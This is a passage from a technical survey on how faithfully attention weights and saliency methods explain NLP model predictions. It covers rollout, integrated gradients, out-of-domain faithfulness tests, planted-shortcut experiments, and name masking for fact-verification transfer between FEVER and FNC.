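| the | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| plot | 0.245 | −0.126 | −0.031 | −0.08 |
| drags | 0.665 | 0.378 | 0.252 | 0.53 |

Scaled attention correctly shows that "plot" counted against the negative label. It gives "the" a score of zero, which differs slightly from the leave-one-out result because deleting a word also raises the weights of the remaining words.

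The sign of a word's influence matters for diagnosing errors, but a list of suspect words doesn't show it. Suppose the FNC-trained copy wrongly answers "not enough info" and "Island" is among its most attended words. The word may have pushed the copy toward that answer, or toward "refuted" but too weakly to change the outcome. In the second case, removing the word's influence would make the copy more confident in its wrong answer.

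Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often explanations are wrong about whether an input raises or lowers the model's confidence. Their test removes the input with the largest score and measures the model's confidence in its original answer. If the score is positive but the confidence rises, the explanation fails. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, including SNLI. Raw attention was among the worst methods, and multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the failures. Four existing measures of faithfulness did not detect the problem.

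Scaled attention is also better at finding the most important word, though not by much. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the top-ranked word from texts in five datasets and counted how often the decision changed. They averaged the results over five encoders, including BERT, for two ways of scoring attention.

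| Ranking | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Scaled attention | 11.7% | 8.2% |

They then gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score, independent of context, that multiplied the word's vector. With this addition, the best result for scaled attention was 14.0%, so even with the best combination, about six out of seven decisions did not change when the top word was removed. In two variants with additive attention, the same addition lowered the result for raw attention from 8.4% to between 6.5% and 7.3%. All these tests used the same kind of text the models were trained on.

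### Tracing attention through the layers

Scaled attention and vector lengths correct a single layer, so neither shows what a vector had already absorbed from other words before reaching that layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W_\ell$. A transformer also adds each position's old vector to the result of attention, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$, and then it multiplies the layers together:

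$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $R$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ came from input word $j$. For a two-layer model that reads "plot drags", suppose the averaged weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

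The rollout is then

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.42 \\ 0.30 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the position of "plot" gives "drags" a weight of only 0.1, but rollout attributes 42% of the final vector at that position to "drags". Most of that share (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38) entered the vector for "plot" in the first layer.

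Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder. For the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from looking at the input words before the layers had mixed them. On a compressed version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, the correlations of raw attention and rollout with gradients were only 0.09 and 0.13.

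Rollout leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply and the networks between attention layers. It also does not take the label into account, so it gives the same scores for why the model answered "not enough info" as for why it did not answer "refuted". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores with gradients and removes negative contributions to produce a separate map for each label. The paper also notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention, not with other methods of assigning relevance.

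Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that rollout, unless adjusted, favors early words in models that read only from left to right, as most current language models do. Researchers still use rollout, as in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies it to transformers that predict a number but treats the result as a description of how attention spreads information, not as the exact path of the model's internal vectors.

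### The argument for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova question whether attention is worth correcting. They note that people who study attention as explanation usually want to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for this purpose, including leave-one-out and gradient-based importance. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer attention, and find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients.

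The main technical argument for replacing attention weights with saliency methods is that these methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. The argument is strong for decomposable attention, where part of each evidence word's influence bypasses the weights. A gradient taken at the word's input vector covers that part too.

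Some saliency methods deal with the weaknesses of plain gradients. A gradient can be close to 0 for an important word if the model is already so confident that small changes no longer matter. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient over $m$ steps between a neutral baseline $b$ and the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

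Suppose an output equals its single input $x$ from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests the input is irrelevant. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients multiply the average gradient between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, by the change in input, 2. The result is 1, the full rise in the output. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words.

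Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any one method, and they concede that deletion creates unusual inputs and that separate scores for each word do not capture the effects of word combinations. Kobayashi and colleagues add that plain gradients, like attention weights, do not account for the size of the vectors being summed, because the gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors is just the weight.

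Saliency methods also disagree with one another. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no such method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. The survey traces many disagreements to choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline. In the example above, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 would make the integrated gradient 0. Both answers are valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

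A developer who replaces attention with saliency must therefore choose among methods that may each give a different list of suspect words. The chosen method can also be less faithful than attention. In Tongloy and colleagues' transformer for sentence pairs, deleting the most attended word changed more than twice as many answers as deleting the word ranked highest by gradient times input. This result refutes the assumption that a gradient must be more faithful than an attention weight, but not the argument for methods built to measure importance, since deletion is one of them.

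Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may be useful for other goals and users. They cite a study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention trained to be helpful than with random or ordinary attention.

### Learning how far to trust each head

In large language models, attention has to compete with direct tests of importance, which are expensive. Testing which parts of a long prompt led to an answer can take dozens of runs of the model for every answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use such tests to learn once which attention heads are informative, and then rely on the weights. Their method, AT2, scores a part $s$ of the prompt by adding up the attention it receives from each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, multiplied by a learned coefficient:

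$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding a random half or so of the prompt each time. They adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how likely the model still was to give its original response. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but a new response needs no further tests.

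Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to "21" in the football report and 0.1 to "Chargers", while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads gives 0.35 for "21" and 0.45 for "Chargers", so "Chargers" seems more important. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 instead gives 0.55 for "21" and 0.17 for "Chargers".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, using 400 examples from each of several summarization and question-answering datasets. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measured how much less likely the response became. AT2 consistently outperformed averaged attention and gradients. It matched a method that fits a new model of importance to every example, which needs at least 32 runs of the language model each time. AT2 took less than half the time of a single run.

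Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the specific task. This suggests that a head's usefulness depends partly on the model, not only on the dataset, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare models trained on different kinds of text. A developer comparing in-domain and out-of-domain copies of a model would have to learn separate coefficients for each, since further training may change what a head does.

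The scores can also improve answers. On questions that require two passages hidden among irrelevant ones, the team kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 tests per question.

AT2 inherits some limits of attention. It adds up separate effects, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of words. Attention also reflects all the words the model might produce next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to support for both, and the scores cannot distinguish the two kinds of support. That would be a problem in diagnosing an error where the wrong answer was only slightly more probable than the right one.

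### Comparing methods on equal terms

Results like these depend on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in one common approach, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and checks how well the model's output is preserved. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more words and so looks more faithful. On IMDB reviews, assigning importance scores at random kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for faithfulness, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and scored less than 0.09.

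Huang and Chan compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Raw attention from the last layer did well at choosing which words to keep, averaging 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365, and the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467.

Raw attention seemed no better than chance at choosing which words to remove, scoring 0.768 and 0.507 on the two models against 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, scored highest at 0.919 and 0.520. But its large lead on the first model comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, the averages on that model are 0.567 for raw attention, 0.550 for Grad-ELLM and 0.502 for random scores. Most methods also beat random scores only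 when more than half of the words remained, which is a poor sign for any diagnosis that relies on three words per example.

Language models that reason in writing raise a further problem, because an answer may depend on the prompt only through earlier lines of the model's own text. CAGE, the method introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), traces influence back through those lines, much as rollout does through layers. Suppose an answer draws 0.3 of its influence from one sentence of the prompt and 0.7 from a line of reasoning, which itself came entirely from a second sentence. Counting only direct influence would credit the first sentence alone, whereas CAGE also credits the second with 0.7.

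Researchers added CAGE to five existing methods and tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Adding CAGE improved coverage of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For attention multiplied by integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.518 to 0.621 on the smallest Llama model but fell from 0.406 to 0.399 on the larger Qwen model. In deletion tests on the same problems, CAGE improved the scores in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

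CAGE sets negative influences to 0 because passing them along makes the totals unstable. It can therefore show which parts of a prompt led to a wrong answer, but not which parts supported the right one and were outweighed.

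## Whether attention stays informative outside the training domain

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kind of text they were trained on. The search for suspect words relies on the attention of a model trained on news articles as it labels Wikipedia claims, most of which it gets wrong. Attention could be informative on familiar text but not on these claims.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested how informative word rankings remain after a change of domain. They trained a BERT model on each of six review datasets: SST and IMDB (films), Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They ran each model on its own test set and on two others with the same labels, for a total of six in-domain and twelve out-of-domain pairings. They ranked the words in each text by raw attention,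 scaled attention (the weight times its gradient), gradient times input, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. They also included a random ranking.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two erasure tests, which DeYoung and colleagues had introduced in 2020, measured the quality of each ranking. Let $R$ be the top-ranked words of a text $x$, and $\hat y$ the label the model predicts from the full text. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident in $\hat y$ when it sees only $R$. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when everything except $R$ remains:

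$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\big), \qquad \text{Comp}(R) = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

Chrysostomou and Aletras put both on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing them with a blank input, written 0:

$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)}$$

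Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 80% with only the top-ranked words, 70% with those words removed, and 50% with a blank input. Then Suff(R) is 0.90 and Suff(0) is 0.60, so the normalized sufficiency is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, and the normalized comprehensiveness is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. The reported scores average the results for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

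### Scores that rise along with the random baseline

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected the scores to be lower out of domain, but in many cases they were higher. Raw attention had higher comprehensiveness out of domain in 10 of the 12 pairings. Taken alone, this would mean that attention explains a model better on unfamiliar text.

The random ranking's score also rose in 10 of the 12 pairings. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. Random words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 on all three datasets, so its choice of words did not cause the increase. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading. They recommend trusting a method out of domain only if it beats the random ranking, and trusting it more the larger its lead.

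One possible cause is that the formula divides by the gap between the model's confidence on the full text and on a blank. If the model is less confident on unfamiliar text, this gap shrinks, and the same drop from masking words gives a higher score. In the example above, a drop of 0.06 from masking random words gives a score of 0.15. If the full-text confidence had been 70%, the same drop would have given 0.30.

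The table shows the comprehensiveness for some of the pairings.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Raw attention | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry goods | Pantry goods | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Digital music | Pantry goods | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Digital music | Instruments | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
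| Pantry goods | Instruments | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Films (IMDB) | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On average, neither raw nor scaled attention became less informative outside the training domain. Scaled attention beat a random ranking by 0.21 in domain and 0.23 out of domain, while raw attention was only slightly better than random in both cases, by 0.05 and 0.06. Raw attention beat the random ranking in 10 of the 12 out-of-domain pairings, in some of them clearly, as with the pantry model on instrument reviews. With the instruments model on pantry reviews, it did worse than random.

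Whether attention was informative depended more on the model than on whether the text was familiar to it. The instruments model's attention was no better than random even on instrument reviews, while the pantry model's was informative on all three kinds of Amazon review. This is a problem for the search for suspect words, which subtracts the in-domain model's list from the out-of-domain model's and needs both to be informative. On pantry reviews, the instruments model's list would be no better than random, so almost any word could remain after the subtraction. On instrument reviews, the instruments model would supply the list being subtracted, which would remove arbitrary words from the pantry model's list.

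The result also depends on how many words are masked. When Chrysostomou and Aletras masked only the top 2% of words, which is about five words of an IMDB review, raw attention scored below random in 6 of the 12 out-of-domain pairings. At 10%, which is two or three words of a typical pantry review, it scored below random in 3. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives large weights to punctuation and separators. This may explain why the highest-ranked words did so badly, since masking a full stop rarely changes the predicted sentiment of a film review.

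In a further test, a second classifier learned from only the top-ranked words. For the shift from IMDB to Yelp, the words chosen by raw attention gave an F1 score of 82.0, against 91.0 for a model that read the full text. For the shift from SST's single sentences to whole IMDB reviews, they gave 52.6 against 84.3, little better than guessing between two labels. Scaled attention gave 87.8 and 81.8 for the same two shifts.

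These domain changes were mild compared with the one from FNC to FEVER. The instruments model scored 68.2 on pantry reviews, only two points less than the pantry model, whereas the fact-checking model lost 42 points when its training data changed. The scores also cover both right and wrong predictions, and attention may not be as informative on the errors as on the average text.

### Different words without overfitting

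The search for suspect words relies on taking a difference between two models' attention as a sign that one of them has learned something it should not have. Chrysostomou and Aletras give examples where that would be wrong. For the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", scaled attention highlighted "delicious" in the pantry model, but "good" and "would recommend" in the models trained on music and instrument reviews.

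Reviews of musical instruments seldom use "delicious", so the instruments model had little chance to learn the word and relied on praise that means the same in every domain. Subtracting one list from the other would therefore flag "good" and "recommend" as possibly spurious, although "good" is clearly relevant in a review. The same happened with a Yelp review of a kouign-amann, a Breton cake, where the Yelp model concentrated on "must taste" and both film models on "amazing".

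In another example, the highlighted word does seem to be carried over from the training domain. For the film review "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the Yelp model concentrated on "behavior", which Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more relevant to restaurants than to films, while the film models concentrated on "funny". They conclude that out-of-domain models highlight words common in their own training data, and suspect that this partly explains the models' lower accuracy. A reader has to understand the reviews to recognize that "behavior" seems carried over from the training domain and "good" does not, because the list of highlighted words doesn't show the difference.

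Large differences in attention are also common between models that both do well. On IMDB reviews, the IMDB and Yelp models shared only 16% of their top 2% of words by raw attention. Yet the Yelp model's F1 score on these reviews was 88.6, compared with 91.1 for the IMDB model. Some of the difference in attention probably comes from the random seed.

Attention does partly reflect the domain. The rank correlation between the attention of the SST and IMDB models, both trained on film reviews, was 0.68, compared with 0.58 between the SST and Yelp models. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that such correlations might show how far apart two domains are. That would be a more modest use of attention than finding the words behind an error, and the data support it better.

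Agreement with an in-domain model does not show that a word ranking is good either. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the most similar rankings across domains, but classifiers trained on the words they picked usually performed worst. Scaled attention and DeepLift agreed less across domains, but classifiers trained on their words did better. Chrysostomou and Aletras infer that low agreement means less reliance on spurious correlations, but the two gradient methods may simply have picked poor words in every domain. Either way, an investigator cannot assume that an out-of-domain model's ranking should match the in-domain model's.

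### Inputs that erasure makes unfamiliar

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure how a model's output changes when words are removed from its input. Masking "delicious" removes what the word contributed, but it also leaves a gap in the sentence, and the model may not have been trained on sentences with gaps. Either change can lower the model's confidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that this makes the resulting explanations misleading, because people expect them to show something else. It compares five ways of removing words, finds that some produce inputs that differ more from the training data, and proposes changing training to address the problem.

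The random baseline partly separates the two effects. Masking random words also leaves holes, so the lead over random words is mostly due to which words were masked. The correction is rough because a sentence missing its adjective may be stranger to a model than one missing its "the".

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this worry into two requirements for a faithful explanation. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict the effect of an intervention on the model to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for that intervention. Zeroing a word's vector or replacing the word with a random one fails validity in an ordinary model, because the result shows how the model extrapolates rather than what the word did.

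Their solution is to train the model on such gaps from the start. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in text in which a special mask token replaces anywhere from none to all of the words. Masking a word to test its importance then gives the model a kind of input it saw throughout training. Adding masked examples when fine-tuning an existing model can also work, on a smaller scale.

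In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) provide some experimental support for the rule. They tested LIME, which hides random subsets of a text's words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. With BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token often gave more accurate results than replacing them with the mask token, and deleting them was worse on average. They suspect the unknown-word token worked better because it appeared during fine-tuning and the mask token did not.

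Applied strictly, the rule would disqualify much of the evidence about attention. Jain and Wallace deleted words from the inputs of models trained only on complete texts, and Serrano and Smith zeroed attention weights that had always been positive in training. The rule is even harder to satisfy out of domain, because the text is unfamiliar before any words are removed. Masking words in FNC articles during training would prepare a model for gaps in those articles but not for gaps in Wikipedia sentences.

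That rule seems too strict for diagnosing errors. Anyone trying to repair a model's behavior on Wikipedia would have reason to check how it handles a Wikipedia sentence without the name "Kauai". The rule is more useful as a warning about what to conclude from such tests. If deleting a word changes the answer, the word affected the output on that input, but the size of the change may be a poor measure of how the model weighs the word in intact text.

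### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a model to use a known shortcut. They add the shortcut to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an explanation points to it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this for attention itself. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier therefore had to use the articles to do better than chance. Their model, a recurrent encoder with one attention layer much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, reached more than 97% accuracy.

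The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a reader of the heat maps would have had no reason to suspect them, although they were the only thing the model could have used. In a few reviews they received more attention than the words next to them, but words elsewhere in the review received even more.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the useful articles were in the first half, the first model that Zhou and colleagues trained put almost all its attention on them, which on its own would have been strong evidence that attention explains the model's decisions. But across that model and ten more copies, the useful articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so the first model's result was a matter of luck. All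 the copies were more than 97% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention is of little use for understanding or debugging a model. Their result is the strongest evidence in the debate that a model can depend entirely on a few words without attending to them, because it doesn't rely on gradient or erasure tests to establish which words matter. It applies most directly to recurrent encoders, which can carry information from a planted word such as "the" to every other position before the attention layer. Decomposable attention does not mix words this way, but a planted word could still determine its answer while receiving little attention, through a path that the attention weights don't affect.

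Zhou and colleagues also trained models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the simpler task, nearly all of them found the articles almost as well as possible, given how many words they had to select, so the information was available. With the decoys present, some left out useful articles and included useless ones.

Bastings and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on other methods. They inserted invented tokens into copies of reviews and Wikipedia comments. The label of each copy depended on a single token, on a token that counted only when a second one was present, or on the order of two tokens. Models trained with these examples scored close to 100% on a test set where only the tokens gave the label, and models trained without them scored 50%.

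They left out attention, which they describe as having weak predictive power. No ranking of the methods they tested held for both BERT and a recurrent model. With BERT, the length of a word's gradient found the planted tokens with a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of nine datasets. With the recurrent model, its precision was about 0.5 on six of the nine. Gradient times input found single planted tokens perfectly in the recurrent model, but its precision with BERT was between 0.29 and 0.59. This is another reason to be careful with studies that judge a transformer's attention by its agreement with gradient times input.

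Planted tokens such as "#0" are nothing like ordinary language, so success with them may not carry over to ordinary text. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) examines how much the choice of test sentences matters, using three 7-billion-parameter language models and two gradient methods, again without attention. For example, in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", "hasn't" must agree with "niece", not "senators", so a good method should rank "niece" near the top.

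Such sentences are grammatical but bizarre. Their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words under the model, was between 176 and 946. Serrano therefore had each model write its own sentences with the same grammatical trap, which had perplexities between 26 and 43, and repeated the test. The conclusions hardly changed. For Mistral, a reader going through the preceding words in order of gradient length reached a relevant one after 32% of them in the bizarre sentences and 21% in the natural ones, compared with 53% and 45% in random order.

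The kind of knowledge involved did change the conclusions. Serrano also had the models name the protagonists of books, where the title is the evidence for the name. Mistral's gradient ranking now went through 26% of the text before reaching a word of the title, compared with 15% for a random order. So unfamiliar wording was less of a problem than the literature on erasure suggests, at least for these methods, but a method that works for verb agreement may fail for facts. Fact verification is closer to naming protagonists than to verb agreement.

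### Shortcuts nobody knows about

Investigating out-of-domain errors is harder than any of these tests, because the investigator doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, they trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after stamping a hospital's tag on the X-rays of children before puberty. They also trained a sound model that ignored the tag. They tested gradient-based heat maps and two other kinds of explanation, but not attention.

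When the tag was in the image, the heat maps usually highlighted it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to an ideal map showing only the tag, the plain gradient map scored 0.65 for the model that used the tag and 0.56 for the sound model, which did not. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have told a viewer very little about which model relied on it.

This false alarm matters for any method that compares two models. If both maps highlight the tag, subtracting one from the other removes it, and the method misses the real shortcut. The two models' maps were more alike when the tag was present (0.51) than when it was absent (0.37). Similarly, a fact-checking model trained on the right domain could attend to a name because it stands out, and the comparison would then fail to flag the name in a model that does misuse it.

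Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that there might be spurious signals. Those who did not know and saw gradient heat maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. None of the explanations led uninformed participants to clearly reject the faulty model. Among informed participants, only those who saw a method that tests for named concepts clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

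*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts. Its subtitle claims only that some "may be effective". Both papers evaluate explanations by comparing a model that has the shortcut with one that lacks it, which is possible only because the researchers built both models.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on a model known to depend on a particular feature before relying on the method. The comparison of FEVER and FNC models would be easy to check this way. An investigator could add an invented name to the evidence in most of the FNC pairs labeled "agree" and retrain the FNC copy. They could then insert the name into FEVER evidence where the correct answer is "refuted" and measure how often it appears among the suspect words when the copy wrongly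 answers "supported". If the procedure missed the planted name, its lists of real names would deserve little confidence.

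## Whether the suspect words cause the errors

Most of the suspect words in the comparison of the FEVER-trained and FNC-trained models were nouns, and many were parts of names. If names mislead a model outside its training domain, hiding them should reduce its errors there. Suntwal and colleagues therefore hid the names in both datasets, a technique called masking or delexicalization. They then retrained the decomposable attention model on each masked dataset and tested it again on the other.

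### Four ways to hide a name

The team used software to find names, dates and numbers, and tried four ways of hiding them. The table shows what each way does to one claim and to the end of its evidence sentence.

| Scheme | Claim | End of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines |
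| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on with |
| Type labels | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on date with organization |
| Numbered labels | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service. | entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1 |
| Numbered labels for more words | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1. | motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on (dates) with organization-c1 |

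Type labels keep only the kind of thing a name refers to. Numbered labels also show which names repeat, because a name has the same label everywhere in the pair. A "c" marks a name that occurs in the claim, and an "e" marks one that occurs only in the evidence. The last scheme also replaces common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories of meaning, so "entered" becomes "motion".

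The software recognized "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the masked pair no longer shows that both texts are about the same aircraft.

### Accuracy with the names hidden

Each column gives the training data and then the test data.

| Scheme | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 48.86% | 41.16% | 83.43% | 68.99% |
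| Deletion | 40.23% | 33.33% | 75.34% | 66.45% |
| Type labels | 46.27% | 35.72% | 76.23% | 69.40% |
| Numbered labels | 53.59% | 46.47% | 82.31% | 65.85% |
| Numbered labels for more words | 46.71% | 51.77% | 75.26% | 45.51% |

Masking improved out-of-domain accuracy in only three of six cases, leaving aside deletion, which Suntwal and colleagues treat as a baseline, although they write that all their masking approaches improved it. Type labels made transfer worse in both directions. The heaviest masking raised the score for transfer from FNC to FEVER by 10.6 points, the paper's headline result, but it lowered the score in the other direction and lowered the score on FNC itself by 23 points. Only the plain numbered labels improved transfer in both directions, by about five points each.

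Type labels and numbered labels hide the same names, but only numbered labels keep track of which names repeat. Scores were higher with numbered labels, by 7.3 points from FEVER to FNC and by 10.8 points from FNC to FEVER. A model can learn to associate a particular name with a class label, which may mislead it elsewhere, but it can also use the name to check that the claim and the evidence are about the same thing. If the claim is about Singapore Airlines and the evidence is about Qantas, type labels turn both into "organization" and hide the mismatch, while numbered labels preserve it as "organization-c1" and "organization-e1". Some of the suspect names may therefore be words that the model needs for matching.

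The gain from numbered labels may also come mostly from explicitly marking the names in the evidence that occur in the claim, rather than from hiding names. Keeping the names and adding only the marks, as in "Singapore Airlines-c1", would separate the two effects, but Suntwal and colleagues report no such test.

The FNC columns need some care, because the paper calls the figures accuracy in one place and "FNC score" in another. About 73% of all FNC pairs (54,894 of 75,385) are unrelated, so a model that always answered "unrelated" would have an accuracy of about 73%, higher than any figure in those columns. The competition's official score gives a correctly identified unrelated pair a quarter of a point and a related pair with the right stance a full point. Always answering "unrelated" would then earn

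$$\frac{0.25 \times 54{,}894}{0.25 \times 54{,}894 + 20{,}491} \approx 40\%$$

The model trained with names deleted scored 40.23% on FNC and 33.33% on FEVER. Always giving the same answer would get almost exactly these results under the official scoring, so the FNC figures are probably official scores. If they are accuracies, even the model trained on FNC did worse than always giving the same answer.

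### What changed in the corrected examples

The group's 2020 follow-up also lists the words that the model attended to most after masking corrected its errors. In the example of the U.S. and the video, the model trained on numbered labels attended most to "LOCATIONc1", the label that replaced "U.S.", and gave the right answer. In a question about Argentina's president, "Argentina" was listed third of three words before masking, and its label was third of three afterwards.

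Panenghat and colleagues take the second case as a sign that the model had come to rely less on the country. The lists hardly support this, since the stand-in for the name has the same rank as the name. If masking corrected these errors by breaking a link between a name and a label, it did so without moving much attention away from the name.

Masking can also create new spurious words. In the team's training data, 62.4% of occurrences of the placeholder for the first person named in a claim were in pairs labeled "agree", compared with 55.1% of all pairs. The benefit also depends on the software that finds the names. When the team trained the model on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, and tested it on medical text, masking raised accuracy only from 51.47% to 51.57%. They suspect this is because the software has no categories for diseases and symptoms.

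### The same method with BERT

Two follow-ups repeated the experiment with BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of general text. In the first, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, used finer name categories, so that a person might become an author and a place a city. They also introduced a form of distillation, in which one model learns partly from another's predictions. A "teacher" reads the original text while a "student" reads the masked text. Each learns from the correct labels, and a further penalty grows with the gap between their predictions:

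$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(y, p_{\text{student}}) + \text{CE}(y, p_{\text{teacher}}) + \text{MSE}(p_{\text{student}}, p_{\text{teacher}})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' label scores. The penalty is meant to give the student some of the information that masking removed.

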